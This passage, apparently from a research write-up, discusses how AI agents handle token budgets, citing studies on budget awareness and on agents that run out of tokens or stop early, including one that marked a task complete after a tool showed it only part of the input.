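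This design tests the effect of telling the agent a token total. Fable 5's reported trouble comes from a countdown in very long sessions. Testing that advice would therefore require another group that sees a running count, and tasks long enough for the count to get low. NVIDIA's study doesn't test it either, because it never compared runs with and without the usage indicator.

A token counter doesn't show an agent how much work remains. *BAGEN* tested five leading agents in four environments and found that the stronger ones were not reliably better at forecasting this. The correlation between general ability and budget awareness was about 0.35, so ability accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in budget awareness. The paper also found that training can improve budget awareness.

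*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) found that agents given the same token budget could err by running out or by stopping too early. Each agent had 5 million tokens to turn a model's abilities into a cheaper tool that could handle many cases. Many used up their tokens, and the harness stopped them. When the researchers let such runs continue, some agents improved substantially, but most of the shortfall in quality remained. Another agent submitted only 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, possibly because a tool had displayed just the first 49 lines of the input.
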